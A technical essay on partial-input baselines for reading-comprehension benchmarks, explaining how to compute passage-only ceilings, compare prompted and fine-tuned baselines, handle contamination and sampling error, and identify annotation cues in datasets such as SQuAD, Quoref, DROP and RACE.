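Random questions are an especially poor choice for a model trained on complete items, because it will try to answer them. Given the lighthouse passage and the question of who repaired the lamp, a good model will mark "Tom Reed". If the withheld question was how long Marsh lit the lamp, the scoring program counts this as an error, although the model might have guessed "thirty years" with no question. When retraining is impossible, it is safer to try several replacements on the development items and use the one that scores highest. A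 failure may be due to the replacement, but any success shows that the items can be answered without the true question.

Prompted language models can also give invalid answers when the input is unusual. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models multiple-choice items without the question, and the models sometimes gave answers such as "(E)" when there were four options. Balepur et al. scored each invalid answer as a random guess, worth 0.25, because they thought the unusual prompt had probably caused it. Scoring these answers as wrong did not change their conclusions.

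Newer models sometimes decline to answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) compared a prompt telling models to use "any strategy necessary" to pick an option with a standard prompt from a widely used evaluation library. With the standard prompt, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with step-by-step reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some other models hardly changed. The lower scores came mainly from models that abstained, so a prompted score should count as a lower bound on what the model could do with a better prompt.

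### Training a model or prompting one

A weak model can miss cues that a stronger one would find. Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only scores on the Children's Book Test depended heavily on which network they used. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT model on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it labelled 70.1% of the test set correctly, about three points more than the simple classifier of 2018.

A model needs to see many items with their answers to learn patterns such as the right option tending to be longer or to come from the end of the passage. Prompting the strongest available language model to answer without the question is quick and requires no training set, but it shows the model at most a few worked examples from the dataset.

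In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same model, Qwen3-4B. They gave the model only the answer options, since most of the benchmarks they used have no passage. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions with ten options each, the model picked the right option 23% of the time when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning, compared with 10% by chance. Prompting alone would have missed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

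Prompting can also make a benchmark look cleaner than it is. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible of four continuations of a short text, and models that saw only the continuations had scored up to 70%. Researchers therefore selected a subset with fewer flaws, GoldenSwag, on which prompted models do worse without the text. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned their options-only model, it scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

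Many recent benchmarks have a test set but no training set. For these, Chandak and colleagues trained a model on a random half of the test items and tested it on the other half. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation, which produces a score for every item. They divided the test set into parts, typically five, fine-tuned a model on all but one, tested it on the remaining part, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. This took about 36 minutes on one processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

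The benchmarks consist of questions about images or videos, and the images and videos were withheld. The comparison is between Qwen2-7B after this training and the same model without any. The scores below are mostly the average probability that the model gave to the correct option.

| Benchmark | Without training | With training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
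| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use template-based questions, and a model can learn a good deal from their answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, a pattern a model could learn only from examples.

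MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, shows the opposite pattern. Training on the other items hardly helped, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image and without training. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. Prompted and trained baselines can therefore disagree in either direction, so it is useful to run both on the same model. The prompted score measures what the model can already do with partial input. The gain from training only roughly measures what the model learns from the dataset, because training also makes it better at answering in the required form. That may explain part of the 5.4-point gain on MMStar, whose builders had already removed items that language models could answer without the image.

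Cross-validation on a reading-comprehension benchmark should also keep all the items on a passage in the same part of the data. Several items usually share a passage, and a random division would put some of them in the training part and others in the test part. In a span benchmark without questions, such items differ only in their answers. A model could memorise the answer to one and give it for another, where it is normally wrong, which would make the passage-only score too low. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the right answer to one item may reveal the answer to another. Brown and colleagues faced the same problem with questions about the same scene and also report results for divisions that keep these together.

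Researchers still often rely on prompting. In 2025, Balepur and colleagues prompted twelve language models with only the answer options for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, and every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Step-by-step reasoning before answering raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations, compared with 27 when the models also had the question. In a preliminary experiment, a small Qwen model also scored above chance after each of two kinds of fine-tuning.

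*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses prompts to flag individual items. Three strong language models answer each item without its question, and a majority vote determines whether the item is flagged. When the toolkit's developers used a single model instead, the ranking of benchmarks by number of shortcuts stayed mostly the same, but each model added its own noise. A single prompted model may therefore be enough to compare whole benchmarks, but it is an unreliable basis for deleting a particular item.

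*EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions about documents, reports a prompted baseline without the document. On one subset, removing the document lowered Mistral-Large's exact match score from 90.1% to 4.0%. On another, two models did no better with the document than without it. *EpiQAL* attributes this to the models' tendency to select too many options when the prompt included a long document. Items can have several correct options, and exact match requires selecting all of them and no others. A small gap can therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from models ignoring the document, so a more lenient score such as F1 is worth checking too.

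### Test items the model has already seen

Kaushik and Lipton trained their networks on each benchmark's own training items. A modern language model has trained on a large part of the public web, which may include the test items of SQuAD or RACE together with their answers. This test-set contamination is a serious problem for a passage-only baseline, because the model may recognise a passage, recall its question, and give the right answer. The score would then be high even if the items had no artifacts.

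How much memorisation could raise the score depends on the answer format. SQuAD has between four and five questions per paragraph. A model that had memorised all of them still could not identify the withheld one, so it would score roughly 20% exact match, about twice QANet's passage-only score in 2018. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the options normally reveal which question is missing, so perfect memory could produce a perfect score.

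In their 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues tested for such memory with three prompts. Each included the question but made it impossible to choose between the options. One repeated the correct answer four times, one left the four options empty, and one had no options. Only a model that remembered the letter of the correct answer could do better than chance. Across four models and three benchmarks, only one result beat always choosing the most common letter, and only barely. This is good evidence against one kind of contamination, but the prompts would not detect a model that remembered an answer's wording but not its letter. In their 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues found that models could often reconstruct the missing question from the options, though never word for word. The study could not rule out that some of the items had leaked.

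Comparing prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same model partly controls for memorisation, since both versions start with the same memorised material. Most of the 18-point gain on MMLU-Pro therefore probably comes from what the model learned from the training items, although fine-tuning might also make memorised material easier to retrieve.

A more direct check is to change the passage. Suppose someone edits the lighthouse passage so that Marsh lit the lamp for twelve years. If a model that isn't shown the question still answers "thirty years", the answer must come from memory. If it answers "twelve years", it may have found a real cue, for example that writers like to ask about durations. New items by the same writers, with passages that appeared after the model's training ended, would also work but cost more to produce.

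## What a passage-only score should be compared with

A passage-only score of 20% is worse than random guessing on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, but on SQuAD the same score might be close to the best any model could do without the question. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know what a model could get with little or no use of the passage (the floor), what a perfect passage-only rule could get (the ceiling), and what the full-input model gets.

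### The floor

Chance is the lowest sensible baseline. Beating it by more than sampling error shows only that the input contains some clue, which may be an obvious one. On CNN, for example, random guessing scores only around 4%, but always choosing the most frequent entity comes within about five points of the trained passage-only model. A simple rule like this is therefore a better baseline for judging whether a trained model has learned anything beyond the obvious clues.

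Another common floor is the score from always predicting the most frequent answer in the training data. For each question word, such as "who" or "when", *DROP* predicts the three most common answers together. For "when" they are "quarter", "end" and "October", because many passages summarize American football games. This rule scored only 0.09% exact match and 1.38 F1 on the development set, since few questions have three answers. Numbers make up 61.94% of the answers, so always giving the same small number might do better, but the paper doesn't report this.

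In multiple-choice benchmarks, the score of a model given only the answer options is a useful second baseline. Berzak and colleagues trained RoBERTa on RACE with neither the passage nor the question, and it chose the right option 40.0% of the time. With the passage and options, it scored 60.8%, which is 35.8 points above chance. The options alone account for 15 of those points, and the passage added the other 20.8.

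The scoring rule can also change the score a model gets by guessing. *MuSiQue* (2021) introduces a benchmark whose questions require facts from two to four paragraphs. In one version, half the items have no answer in the text, and the model has to recognise them. If each item were scored separately, always saying "answerable" would be right half the time. Instead, the benchmark pairs each answerable item with a nearly identical unanswerable one and gives credit only if the model judges both correctly. Always saying "answerable" then scores zero, and random guessing judges both items correctly in only a quarter of the pairs.

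### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose workers write five questions about the lighthouse passage, and the answers are "Edith Marsh", "thirty years", "1871", "Edith Marsh" and "Tom Reed". A passage-only model receives the same input for each question, so if it follows a fixed rule, it gives the same answer every time. The best choice is "Edith Marsh", which is right for two of the five questions, so no fixed rule that uses only the passage can score above 40% on these items.

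The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Let there be *T* passages and *N* questions in total. For each passage *t*, find the answer that is correct for the largest number of its questions, and call that number *m*ₜ. A fixed rule gets at most *m*ₜ questions right on passage *t*, so

passage-only ceiling = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*_T) / *N*.

If no two questions about a passage have the same answer, every *m*ₜ is 1 and the ceiling is *T*/*N*, the number of passages divided by the number of questions. Repeated answers raise the ceiling, so a passage-only score above *T*/*N* proves that some answers repeat.

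Two details of scoring can raise the ceiling further. If each question has several reference answers, *m*ₜ has to count every question that accepts the chosen answer. If one question accepts "Edith Marsh" or "Marsh" and another accepts "Marsh" or "the keeper", then "Marsh" is right for both. F1 also gives partial credit, so the F1 ceiling is at least as high as the exact-match ceiling. To find it, one picks the answer with the highest total F1 for each passage. Computing either ceiling takes a short program and the dataset, while *T*/*N* requires only two published counts.

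### The ceiling on three span benchmarks

The ratios in this table were calculated from published statistics and don't appear in the papers that report the passage-only scores. All three rows use development-set counts.

| Benchmark | Passages | Questions | *T*/*N* | Passage-only exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 582 | 9,536 | 6.1% | 0.13% |
| Quoref | 454 | 2,418 | 18.8% | 19.77% |
| SQuAD | 2,067 | 10,570 | 19.6% | 10.9% |

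The SQuAD counts come from *SberQuAD* (Efimov, Chertok and colleagues, 2019), a paper about a Russian counterpart of the benchmark. The ratio in SQuAD's training set is 21.6%. Each development question in SQuAD and DROP has at least three reference answers, so the true ceilings on the development sets may be somewhat higher than the ratios, even if the workers' original answers never repeat.

A passage-only model can't distinguish between the five questions on a SQuAD paragraph, so if answers rarely repeat, it could not score much above 20%. QANet scored 10.9%, more than half of that limit, compared with 70.7% on the full input. A fixed rule with the same passage-only score would have picked a span that a worker asked about in as many as 56% of the paragraphs. Random guessing, at 1.1% exact match, would do so in about 6%. Much of the gap between QANet's two scores would exist on any span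 benchmark with five questions per paragraph, so the low passage-only score is weaker evidence of careful design than Kaushik and Lipton took it to be.

Their model did not strictly follow a fixed rule, because it received a random question with each passage and could answer two items about the same paragraph differently. But a random question contains no information about the real one, so the ceiling still holds on average, although a lucky run could exceed it slightly.

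Dasigi and colleagues replaced Quoref's questions with empty strings, so their models gave one answer per paragraph. BERT's 19.77% amounts to about 478 correct answers on 454 paragraphs, which is possible only if some questions about the same paragraph share an answer. On the test set, it got about 539 right on 477 paragraphs. These counts prove only a few dozen repeated answers, but the true number is probably much larger, since BERT is unlikely to have found a correct answer in every paragraph.

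The instructions to Quoref's workers show how this can happen. They include five sample questions about a paragraph on the pyramid of the pharaoh Unas. One asks whose pyramid stood in North Saqqara, and another asks for whose afterlife the builders carved spells into its walls. Both answers are "Unas", so a model that gives the same answer to all five questions can score up to 40% on this paragraph, instead of the 20% possible if every answer were different. Dasigi and colleagues describe only one reference answer per question, so alternative wordings are unlikely to explain the result. A model that can mark only one span is also at a disadvantage, because 9.1% of the development answers consist of several.

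### The two baselines on DROP

DROP's passage-only score is far below even its low ceiling. *DROP* evaluated its baselines on the development set, replacing whichever input was withheld with zeros.

| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Common answers for each question word | 0.09 | 1.38 |
| Passage-only QANet | 0.13 | 2.27 |
| Question-only QANet | 4.28 | 8.07 |
| Full-input QANet | 27.50 | 30.44 |

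An exact-match score of 0.13% is about 12 correct answers out of 9,536. One correct answer per paragraph would have given 582 correct answers. The F1 score is low partly because DROP's version of F1 gives no credit when the numbers in the answer are wrong, even if other words match.

QANet can only copy spans from the passage, so it was trained without the 45% of training questions whose answers do not appear there. This restriction alone does not explain why the model got only 12 answers right. Single spans and dates make up about a third of the development answers, or between five and six per paragraph, so nearly every paragraph probably contained at least one answer the model could have produced. For span answers, the baseline is reasonably good evidence that little can be predicted from the passage alone.

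One possible reason is that workers could submit only questions that BiDAF, an older reading model running in the background, answered incorrectly. BiDAF was given both the question and the passage, but this filter may also have removed many questions whose answers are easy to guess from the passage alone.

The baseline is nearly useless for number answers. If most counting questions about football games had the answer "2" or "3", a passage-only QANet could not exploit that pattern unless the number appeared in the text. The same paper introduces NAQANet, a version that can also count, add and subtract, which raised full-input exact match from 27.50% to 46.20%. A passage-only NAQANet would have tested the number answers much better, but the paper reports passage-only results only for the span model.

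The question-only model did better because DROP allows answers that are spans of the question. For example, "Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona?" includes both possible answers, so a model that picks one of the two places will often be right. The passage-only ceiling also doesn't apply to this model, since its input changes from question to question. Its higher score therefore doesn't prove that the questions have more artifacts than the passages.

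*DROP* concludes that the heuristic baselines do poorly, "hopefully attesting to relatively small biases". The word "hopefully" is appropriate because most answers are of a kind that neither trained baseline could properly test.

### Benchmarks where the ceiling does not bind

The ceiling on a passage-only score is low only when the model receives the same input for questions with different answers. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each question has its own options, so the input changes even if the passage doesn't. A fixed rule can then choose "taught at a school" from one set of options and "Tom Reed" from another. This is how the model without questions could score 60.8% on the RACE test set, which has 1,407 passages and 4,934 questions, a ratio of 28.5%.

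Some span benchmarks avoid the limit by giving every question its own text. MuSiQue gives each question 20 paragraphs, some containing the necessary facts and the rest serving as distractors. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA give each question ten. If every question has a different set of paragraphs, *T* equals *N* and the ceiling is 100%. A passage-only exact match of 15% would then not be directly comparable with 15% on SQuAD.

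The general method is to group items by the exact input the model receives, count the items in each group for which the group's most widely accepted answer is correct, add up the counts and divide by the total number of items. This works for any partial-input baseline, including question-only models on benchmarks that repeat the same question about different passages.

### Differences and shares

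Let *F* be the full-input score, *P* the passage-only score and *c* the chance level. The simplest measure of the gap is *F* − *P*. Another is the share of the full-input model's lead over chance that the passage-only model keeps:

share kept = (*P* − *c*) / (*F* − *c*).

The table uses RoBERTa for RACE, QANet for SQuAD and DROP, and BERT for Quoref. Scores on SQuAD, DROP and Quoref are exact match, and the chance level for Quoref and DROP is close enough to zero to ignore.

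| Benchmark | *F* | *P* | *c* | *F* − *P* | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 82.9 | 60.8 | 25 | 22.1 | 0.62 |
| Quoref | 58.44 | 19.77 | 0 | 38.67 | 0.34 |
| SQuAD | 70.7 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 59.8 | 0.14 |
| DROP | 27.50 | 0.13 | 0 | 27.37 | 0.005 |

RACE and DROP have similar raw differences but very different shares, since DROP's difference is small only because the full-input model was weak. The share also has problems. On SQuAD, a perfect passage-only rule would have a share of only about 0.27 if answers never repeated, so the share of 0.14 is not as low as it seems. The share can also exceed 1. It is about 1.9 on task 3 of bAbI, where chance is about 17% and the memory network did better without the question.

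The share also depends on the choice of floor. Using the options-only score of 40.0% instead of chance lowers the share for RACE from 0.62 to 0.48. The higher figure covers everything a model can get without the question, while the lower one covers only what the passage adds to the options. Both are reasonable, but a paper has to state which one it reports.

Kaushik and Lipton's published differences, called Δ(min), compare the full model's score with the better of the question-only and passage-only scores. On bAbI task 18, Δ(min) is only 2 points because the question-only model did nearly as well as the full model. The passage-only model scored 40 points below the full model. Δ(min) is useful for finding out whether a model can do without one of its inputs, but not which one.

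Percentages are easy to confuse with percentage points when comparing a score with chance. Berzak and colleagues found that RoBERTa got 47.1% on RACE without the passage, and wrote that patterns in the questions and answers could in principle explain 22% of its performance. They seem to have subtracted the 25% chance level from 47.1%, which gives 22 percentage points. That difference is 38% of RoBERTa's lead over chance when it has the passage.

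### How many items both models solve

The formula for the share follows from assuming that a model can answer a fraction *k* of the items and guesses at random on the rest, with accuracy *c*. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Under this assumption, *k* on RACE is 77% for the full-input model and 48% for the passage-only model, and the ratio of the two is 0.62.

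Real models can partly narrow down an item's options, which the formula doesn't account for. A passage-only model might rule out two of the four options on every item and guess between the other two. It would score 50%, and the formula would give *k* = 33%, although the model couldn't determine the answer to any item. So the 0.62 for RACE should not be read as the proportion of the full model's success that comes from artifacts.

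The two scores also don't determine the percentage of items that both models answered correctly. It is at least *F* + *P* − 100, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *F* and *P*. For RACE, this gives the following limits, in percent of all items.

| | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 43.7 | 60.8 |
| Only the full-input model right | 39.2 | 22.1 |
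| Only the passage-only model right | 17.1 | 0 |
| Neither right | 0 | 17.1 |

The 22-point gap means that the model solves at least 22% of the items, and possibly as many as 39%, only when it is given the question as well as the passage. Researchers who keep the results for each item can count these items exactly, and publishing those results would let others do so.

Even an exact count of the items that a passage-only model can guess would not show how many items the full-input model solved through artifacts. The full-input model may have answered some of the guessable items by matching the question to the passage. Artifacts can also help it on items that the passage-only model gets wrong. If a cue narrows four options to two and the question settles the choice between them, the passage-only model may fail on the item while the full-input model succeeds. The gap between their scores would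 then overstate the question's contribution, because the cue also helped.

### Information gained from the question

Accuracy registers only whether the model's first choice is right. Suppose a passage-only model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.5, with the rest spread over the other three, and a model that also has the question gives it 0.9. Both choose correctly, so the accuracy gap on this item is zero. But the question has made the model much more certain. The gain is

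log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5 = log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits.

A gain of one bit means the probability doubled. If the probability had fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 instead, the gain would be −2.32 bits.

The average of this gain over a test set estimates conditional usable information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) explains why usable information depends on the kind of model. Encrypting a text removes none of its information in the classical sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a model such as BERT can use almost none of that information. Usable information therefore measures how well the best model in a given family, *V*, can predict the answer.

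For reading comprehension, the quantity is

*I*(question → answer | passage) = *H*(answer | passage) − *H*(answer | passage, question).

Each *H* is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best model in the family gives to the correct answer when it has the inputs after the bar. In a multiple-choice benchmark, both models also see the options. To estimate the quantity, a researcher would:

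1. Fine-tune one model on passages without questions and another of the same type on complete items.
2. Record the probability that each model gives to the correct answer on every held-out item.
3. Subtract the first model's log-probability from the second's.
4. Average the differences over all items.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the conditional form to study what the internal layers of language models encode. Until then, researchers had usually scored a layer by itself and subtracted a simple baseline's score, so a layer that contained only what the baseline lacked could look worse than the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues instead trained one classifier on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the layer together, so the layer only had to add what was missing.

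A question that is useless on its own can likewise be essential once the model has the passage. The SNLI results of Ethayarajh and colleagues show the same effect with premises and hypotheses. For entailed hypotheses, the premise alone gave BERT 0.032 bits of information about the label, the hypothesis alone 0.573 and the two together 1.188. The premise therefore adds about 0.6 bits once the model has the hypothesis, nearly twenty times as much as it provides alone. The accuracy gap *F* − *P* also captures what the question adds in combination with the passage, because the full-input model receives both.

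*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turned such measurements into pass-or-fail tests for datasets. Its "insufficiency" test checks that some part of the input is not enough by itself. Applied to a reading benchmark, the test would pass if the question added more than 0.01 bits to the passage. That is a very low bar, equivalent to raising a probability from 0.5 to about 0.503. Because the result can depend on the threshold, the number of bits is more useful in a benchmark report than a pass or fail. In a hate-speech dataset examined in the paper, for example, the test that offensive words are not sufficient passes at 0.01 bits and fails at 0.1.

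The measure has also been extended to free-text answers by averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens. It can then be applied to span benchmarks, but the result is in bits per token, so comparing it with a multiple-choice result would be misleading.

In theory the question can never have negative usable information, because the model family must include models that ignore it. An estimate can still be negative if training goes badly. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that usable information on SNLI fell to its lowest level after ten rounds of training, while accuracy had declined only slightly. The models assigned less probability to correct answers long before they began to predict wrong ones. The measure therefore requires more care with overfitting than accuracy does, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that estimates from small datasets may be far from the true value. None of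 these three papers applies the measure to the question and passage of a reading benchmark, so there are no published figures to compare with the accuracy gaps for RACE or SQuAD.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked, and a different selection would have produced slightly different scores. The usual standard error treats every item as independent, but Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that questions about the same passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong.

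Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the passage as the unit of sampling. With Anthropic's models, clustering raised the standard error from 0.46 to 0.51 points on the high-school part of RACE, which has about three questions per passage. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, widening the 95% interval from about ±0.9 to ±2.6 points.

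For the gap, the calculation should use the difference between the two models on each item. Let *d* be the full-input model's score on an item minus the passage-only model's, and let *D* be the average of *d* over all *N* items. The steps are:

1. For each passage, add up *d* − *D* over its questions.
2. Square each passage's total, and add the squares together.
3. Take the square root, and divide by *N*.

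Working with differences usually reduces the standard error, because both models tend to answer the same items correctly. The size of the reduction depends on how much their correct answers overlap. For the 22.1-point gap on RACE, the standard error is 0.6 points at the largest possible overlap and 1.0 at the smallest, before any correction for clustering. Sampling error therefore doesn't cast doubt on the finding that RoBERTa does much better with the question.

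Clustering can instead reduce the standard error for a passage-only model on a span benchmark. If five questions about a paragraph have five different answers, a fixed rule that gets one right must get the other four wrong, so its results within a paragraph are negatively correlated. If the rule got one question right in 56% of such paragraphs, the clustered standard error would be about 30% smaller than the ordinary one.

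All these formulas assume a fairly large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, including tests with several questions per passage, and recommends a Bayesian model that allows difficulty to vary between passages. The smaller part of MCTest is an obvious candidate for such a model because its 240 test questions come from only 60 stories.

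## Which cues a passage-only model uses

A passage-only score above the floor doesn't identify the cue behind it. Researchers can look for the cue in three steps.

1. Read the model's predictions and note what they have in common, such as their type, their place in the passage or how often they occur there. Wrong answers are especially useful, because a right answer could have come from almost any rule.
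2. Write the suspected rule as a baseline of its own and score it. If it gets nearly as many items right as the trained model and mostly picks the same answers, it probably explains most of the score.
3. Test both on items by writers who contributed nothing to the training set, preferably about the same passages. If the scores drop, the cue probably depended at least partly on the original writers.

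### The most frequent entity in Quoref

Dasigi and colleagues built Quoref to test coreference, the skill of recognising that different expressions refer to the same person or thing. A reader of the lighthouse passage uses this skill to work out whose nephew Tom Reed is. The benchmark has about 24,000 questions on 4,702 Wikipedia paragraphs. About 40% of the paragraphs are film plots, which usually mention many characters.

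The workers had to find two or more expressions for the same thing and write a question that a reader could answer only by connecting them. While they wrote, a BERT model trained on SQuAD tried to answer each question, and they could submit a question only if the model's answer differed from theirs. This filter was meant to exclude questions that a model could answer from obvious word cues. Dasigi and colleagues chose 21 workers in two rounds and paid them $7 for ten questions, which typically took 20 minutes. In a sample of 100 questions, the researchers judged that 78 required coreference.

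They then trained passage-only versions of BERT and XLNet, another pretrained language model. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Passage-only BERT | 25.56 | 29.27 |
| Passage-only XLNet | 27.59 | 28.24 |
| Full-input BERT | 64.95 | 66.39 |
| Full-input XLNet | 71.49 | 70.51 |

Dasigi and colleagues read the passage-only predictions and found that the baseline almost always answered with the passage's most frequent entity. On the lighthouse passage, it would probably answer "Edith Marsh" every time.

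They did not report a score for the rule itself, but their analysis of the full-input models gives a rough estimate of how common such answers are. The answer was the first or the most frequent entity for 51% of the development questions that full BERT answered correctly and 12% of those it got wrong. If "correctly" means an exact match, which BERT achieved on 58.44% of the questions, these entities are the answer to about 0.58 × 51% + 0.42 × 12% = 35% of all questions. The figures for XLNet (48%, 11% and an exact match of 64.52%) also give 35%. Passage-only BERT's exact match of 19.77% is lower, partly because it can give only one answer per passage, while the 35% counts two candidates.

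The same figures imply that full BERT answered about 86% of these questions correctly and 44% of the rest. Dasigi and colleagues conclude that the full models exploit the pattern to some extent. That is plausible, but questions about a main character may also be easier for other reasons. Excluding questions with multi-part answers, which BERT cannot give, raises the 44% to at most 51%.

### Whether the cue comes from the text or the writers

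Dasigi and colleagues ran the baseline to look for crowdsourcing artifacts, but they attribute the pattern to the passages, since Wikipedia paragraphs are often about one entity and many stories have a single protagonist. The passage-only score was still fairly low, so they infer that a large majority of the questions probably require coreference. The baseline doesn't support that inference, because a low score shows only that most items require the question, and a model might use the question just to match words.

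The cue is not strictly an annotation artifact if it comes from the passages themselves. A plot summary about one woman mentions her more than anyone else, so her name would often be the answer in a fair sample of questions, whoever wrote them. The workers may also have made the main character the answer more often than a fair sample would, for instance because a familiar name is quick to find and check.

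The task itself probably contributed too. An entity with ten mentions has 45 pairs of expressions to connect, while an entity with two mentions has only one. Even a worker who picked pairs at random would ask mostly about the main character.

Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, came close to a test with an unseen writer. They had a student write 200 new questions about passages from Quoref's development set. They also used a program to turn CoNLL-2012, an existing coreference dataset, into questions, so no person chose what to ask. The table gives the percentage of items answered correctly by picking a random person's name from the passage and by a model trained without questions.

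| Baseline | Quoref | New questions on Quoref passages | Converted coreference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person's name | 9.39 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Model trained without questions | 21.51 | 11.62 | 11.60 |

(Wu and colleagues changed only the training data, so the model apparently had the questions at test time.)

Both baselines did much worse on the student's questions, which suggests that the passages alone don't produce the cue. But the student's task also differed from the original workers' task. The new questions had to connect expressions in different sentences, and Wu and colleagues chose passages according to how many names and pronouns they contained. When a passage has more names, each one is less likely to be the answer. A better-controlled test would give new writers the original instructions and a random sample of the original passages.

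The 11.60% score on the converted data suggests that some answers remain predictable even when nobody selects the questions. The comparison with Quoref is rough because the texts and question style differ.

### Predicting what a writer will ask about

The writer of an item settles on both an answer and a question. The probability of a particular pair is

P(question, answer | passage) = P(answer | passage) × P(question | answer, passage).

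A passage-only model on a span benchmark learns P(answer | passage), the probability that a given phrase is what the writer asked about, whether the writer thought of the answer or the question first. Question-generation researchers train models to do the same thing, because a system given only a passage has to find something worth asking about before it can write a question.

Du and Cardie (2017), in *Identifying Where to Focus in Reading Comprehension for Neural Question Generation*, predicted which sentences of a SQuAD passage workers would ask about. *Harvesting Paragraph-Level Question-Answer Pairs from Wikipedia* (2018) trained a system on SQuAD paragraphs paired with all the answers they contain. Subramanian, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Models for Key Phrase Extraction and Question Generation*, compared a trained model with a tagger that returns every name, date and number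 in the text. They tested the two systems on SQuAD and NewsQA, a crowd-written benchmark based on news articles.

Because a passage has several answers, F1 is adapted here to compare sets of phrases. Precision is the average word overlap between each predicted phrase and its closest answer, and recall is the average overlap between each answer and its closest prediction.

| Benchmark | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
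|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | All names, dates and numbers | 0.295 | 0.547 | 0.347 |
| SQuAD | Trained model | 0.448 | 0.387 | 0.404 |
| NewsQA | All names, dates and numbers | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.183 |
| NewsQA | Trained model | 0.467 | 0.427 | 0.435 |

On SQuAD, much of what the model learned seems to be that workers ask about names and figures, since the tagger's F1 is only about six points below the model's. On NewsQA, most names in an article don't answer any question, and the trained model's F1 is more than twice the tagger's, so the model must have learned which phrases people ask about as well as which types.

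These scores are not comparable with QANet's passage-only F1 of 14.8 on SQuAD. The phrase extractor can return several phrases and gets credit for matching the answer to any question about the passage, whereas QANet returns one answer, which is scored against a particular question. The two results may still reflect a similar ability to predict what workers ask about.

Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, used this method to generate 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia. One model picks passages that people are likely to ask about, a second extracts likely answers, and a third writes the questions. A question-answering system then answers each question, and the pair is kept only if that answer matches the extracted one. The answer extractor is a BERT model trained on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions people typed into Google. For a 100-word passage, it scores every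 run of up to 30 tokens, roughly 2,500 candidates, and keeps the best eight.

With four questions per extracted answer, the surviving pairs contain 89.8% of the validation answers in Natural Questions and 90.9% of those in TriviaQA, another question-answering benchmark. An answer counts as covered if it appears anywhere among the 53.8 million pairs, whatever the passage, so these figures don't measure passage-only accuracy. The extractor also covered more of these answers than a named-entity tagger did, while extracting fewer phrases (76.4 million against 122.2 million), which is better evidence that it learned what people ask about.

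The people who typed those questions into Google were not looking at a passage and had no instructions, so some regularities in what people ask about have nothing to do with how a benchmark's builders collected its questions. These regularities are useful for generating questions, but in a benchmark they let a model guess the answer, even if they arise naturally from what interests people.

Another way to study this is to test whether people or models can guess the question from the text. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), people who saw a text and three possible questions picked the original 60% of the time, compared with 76% for a language model and 33% by chance. When people had to write the question themselves, only 21.61% of their guesses were very similar in meaning to the original.

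### Position in the passage

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) counted where SQuAD's answers are in *Look at the First Sentence*. Of the 87,599 answers in the training set, 32% are in the first sentence of the paragraph, 24% in the second, 18% in the third and 12% in the fourth. In the development set, 34% are in the first sentence.

Part of the decline across sentence positions is automatic, because shorter paragraphs have no fifth sentence. Workers may also have started at the top and run out of time, and first sentences may contain more names and dates. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

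A passage-only model has full access to sentence position, because its input preserves the order of the sentences. Position alone is of limited use, since the model still has to pick the right phrase within the sentence. The first sentences of the development set's 2,067 paragraphs contain 3,637 answers, or about 1.8 per paragraph, so a model that guesses only from the first sentence has less text to search and often more than one answer to find.

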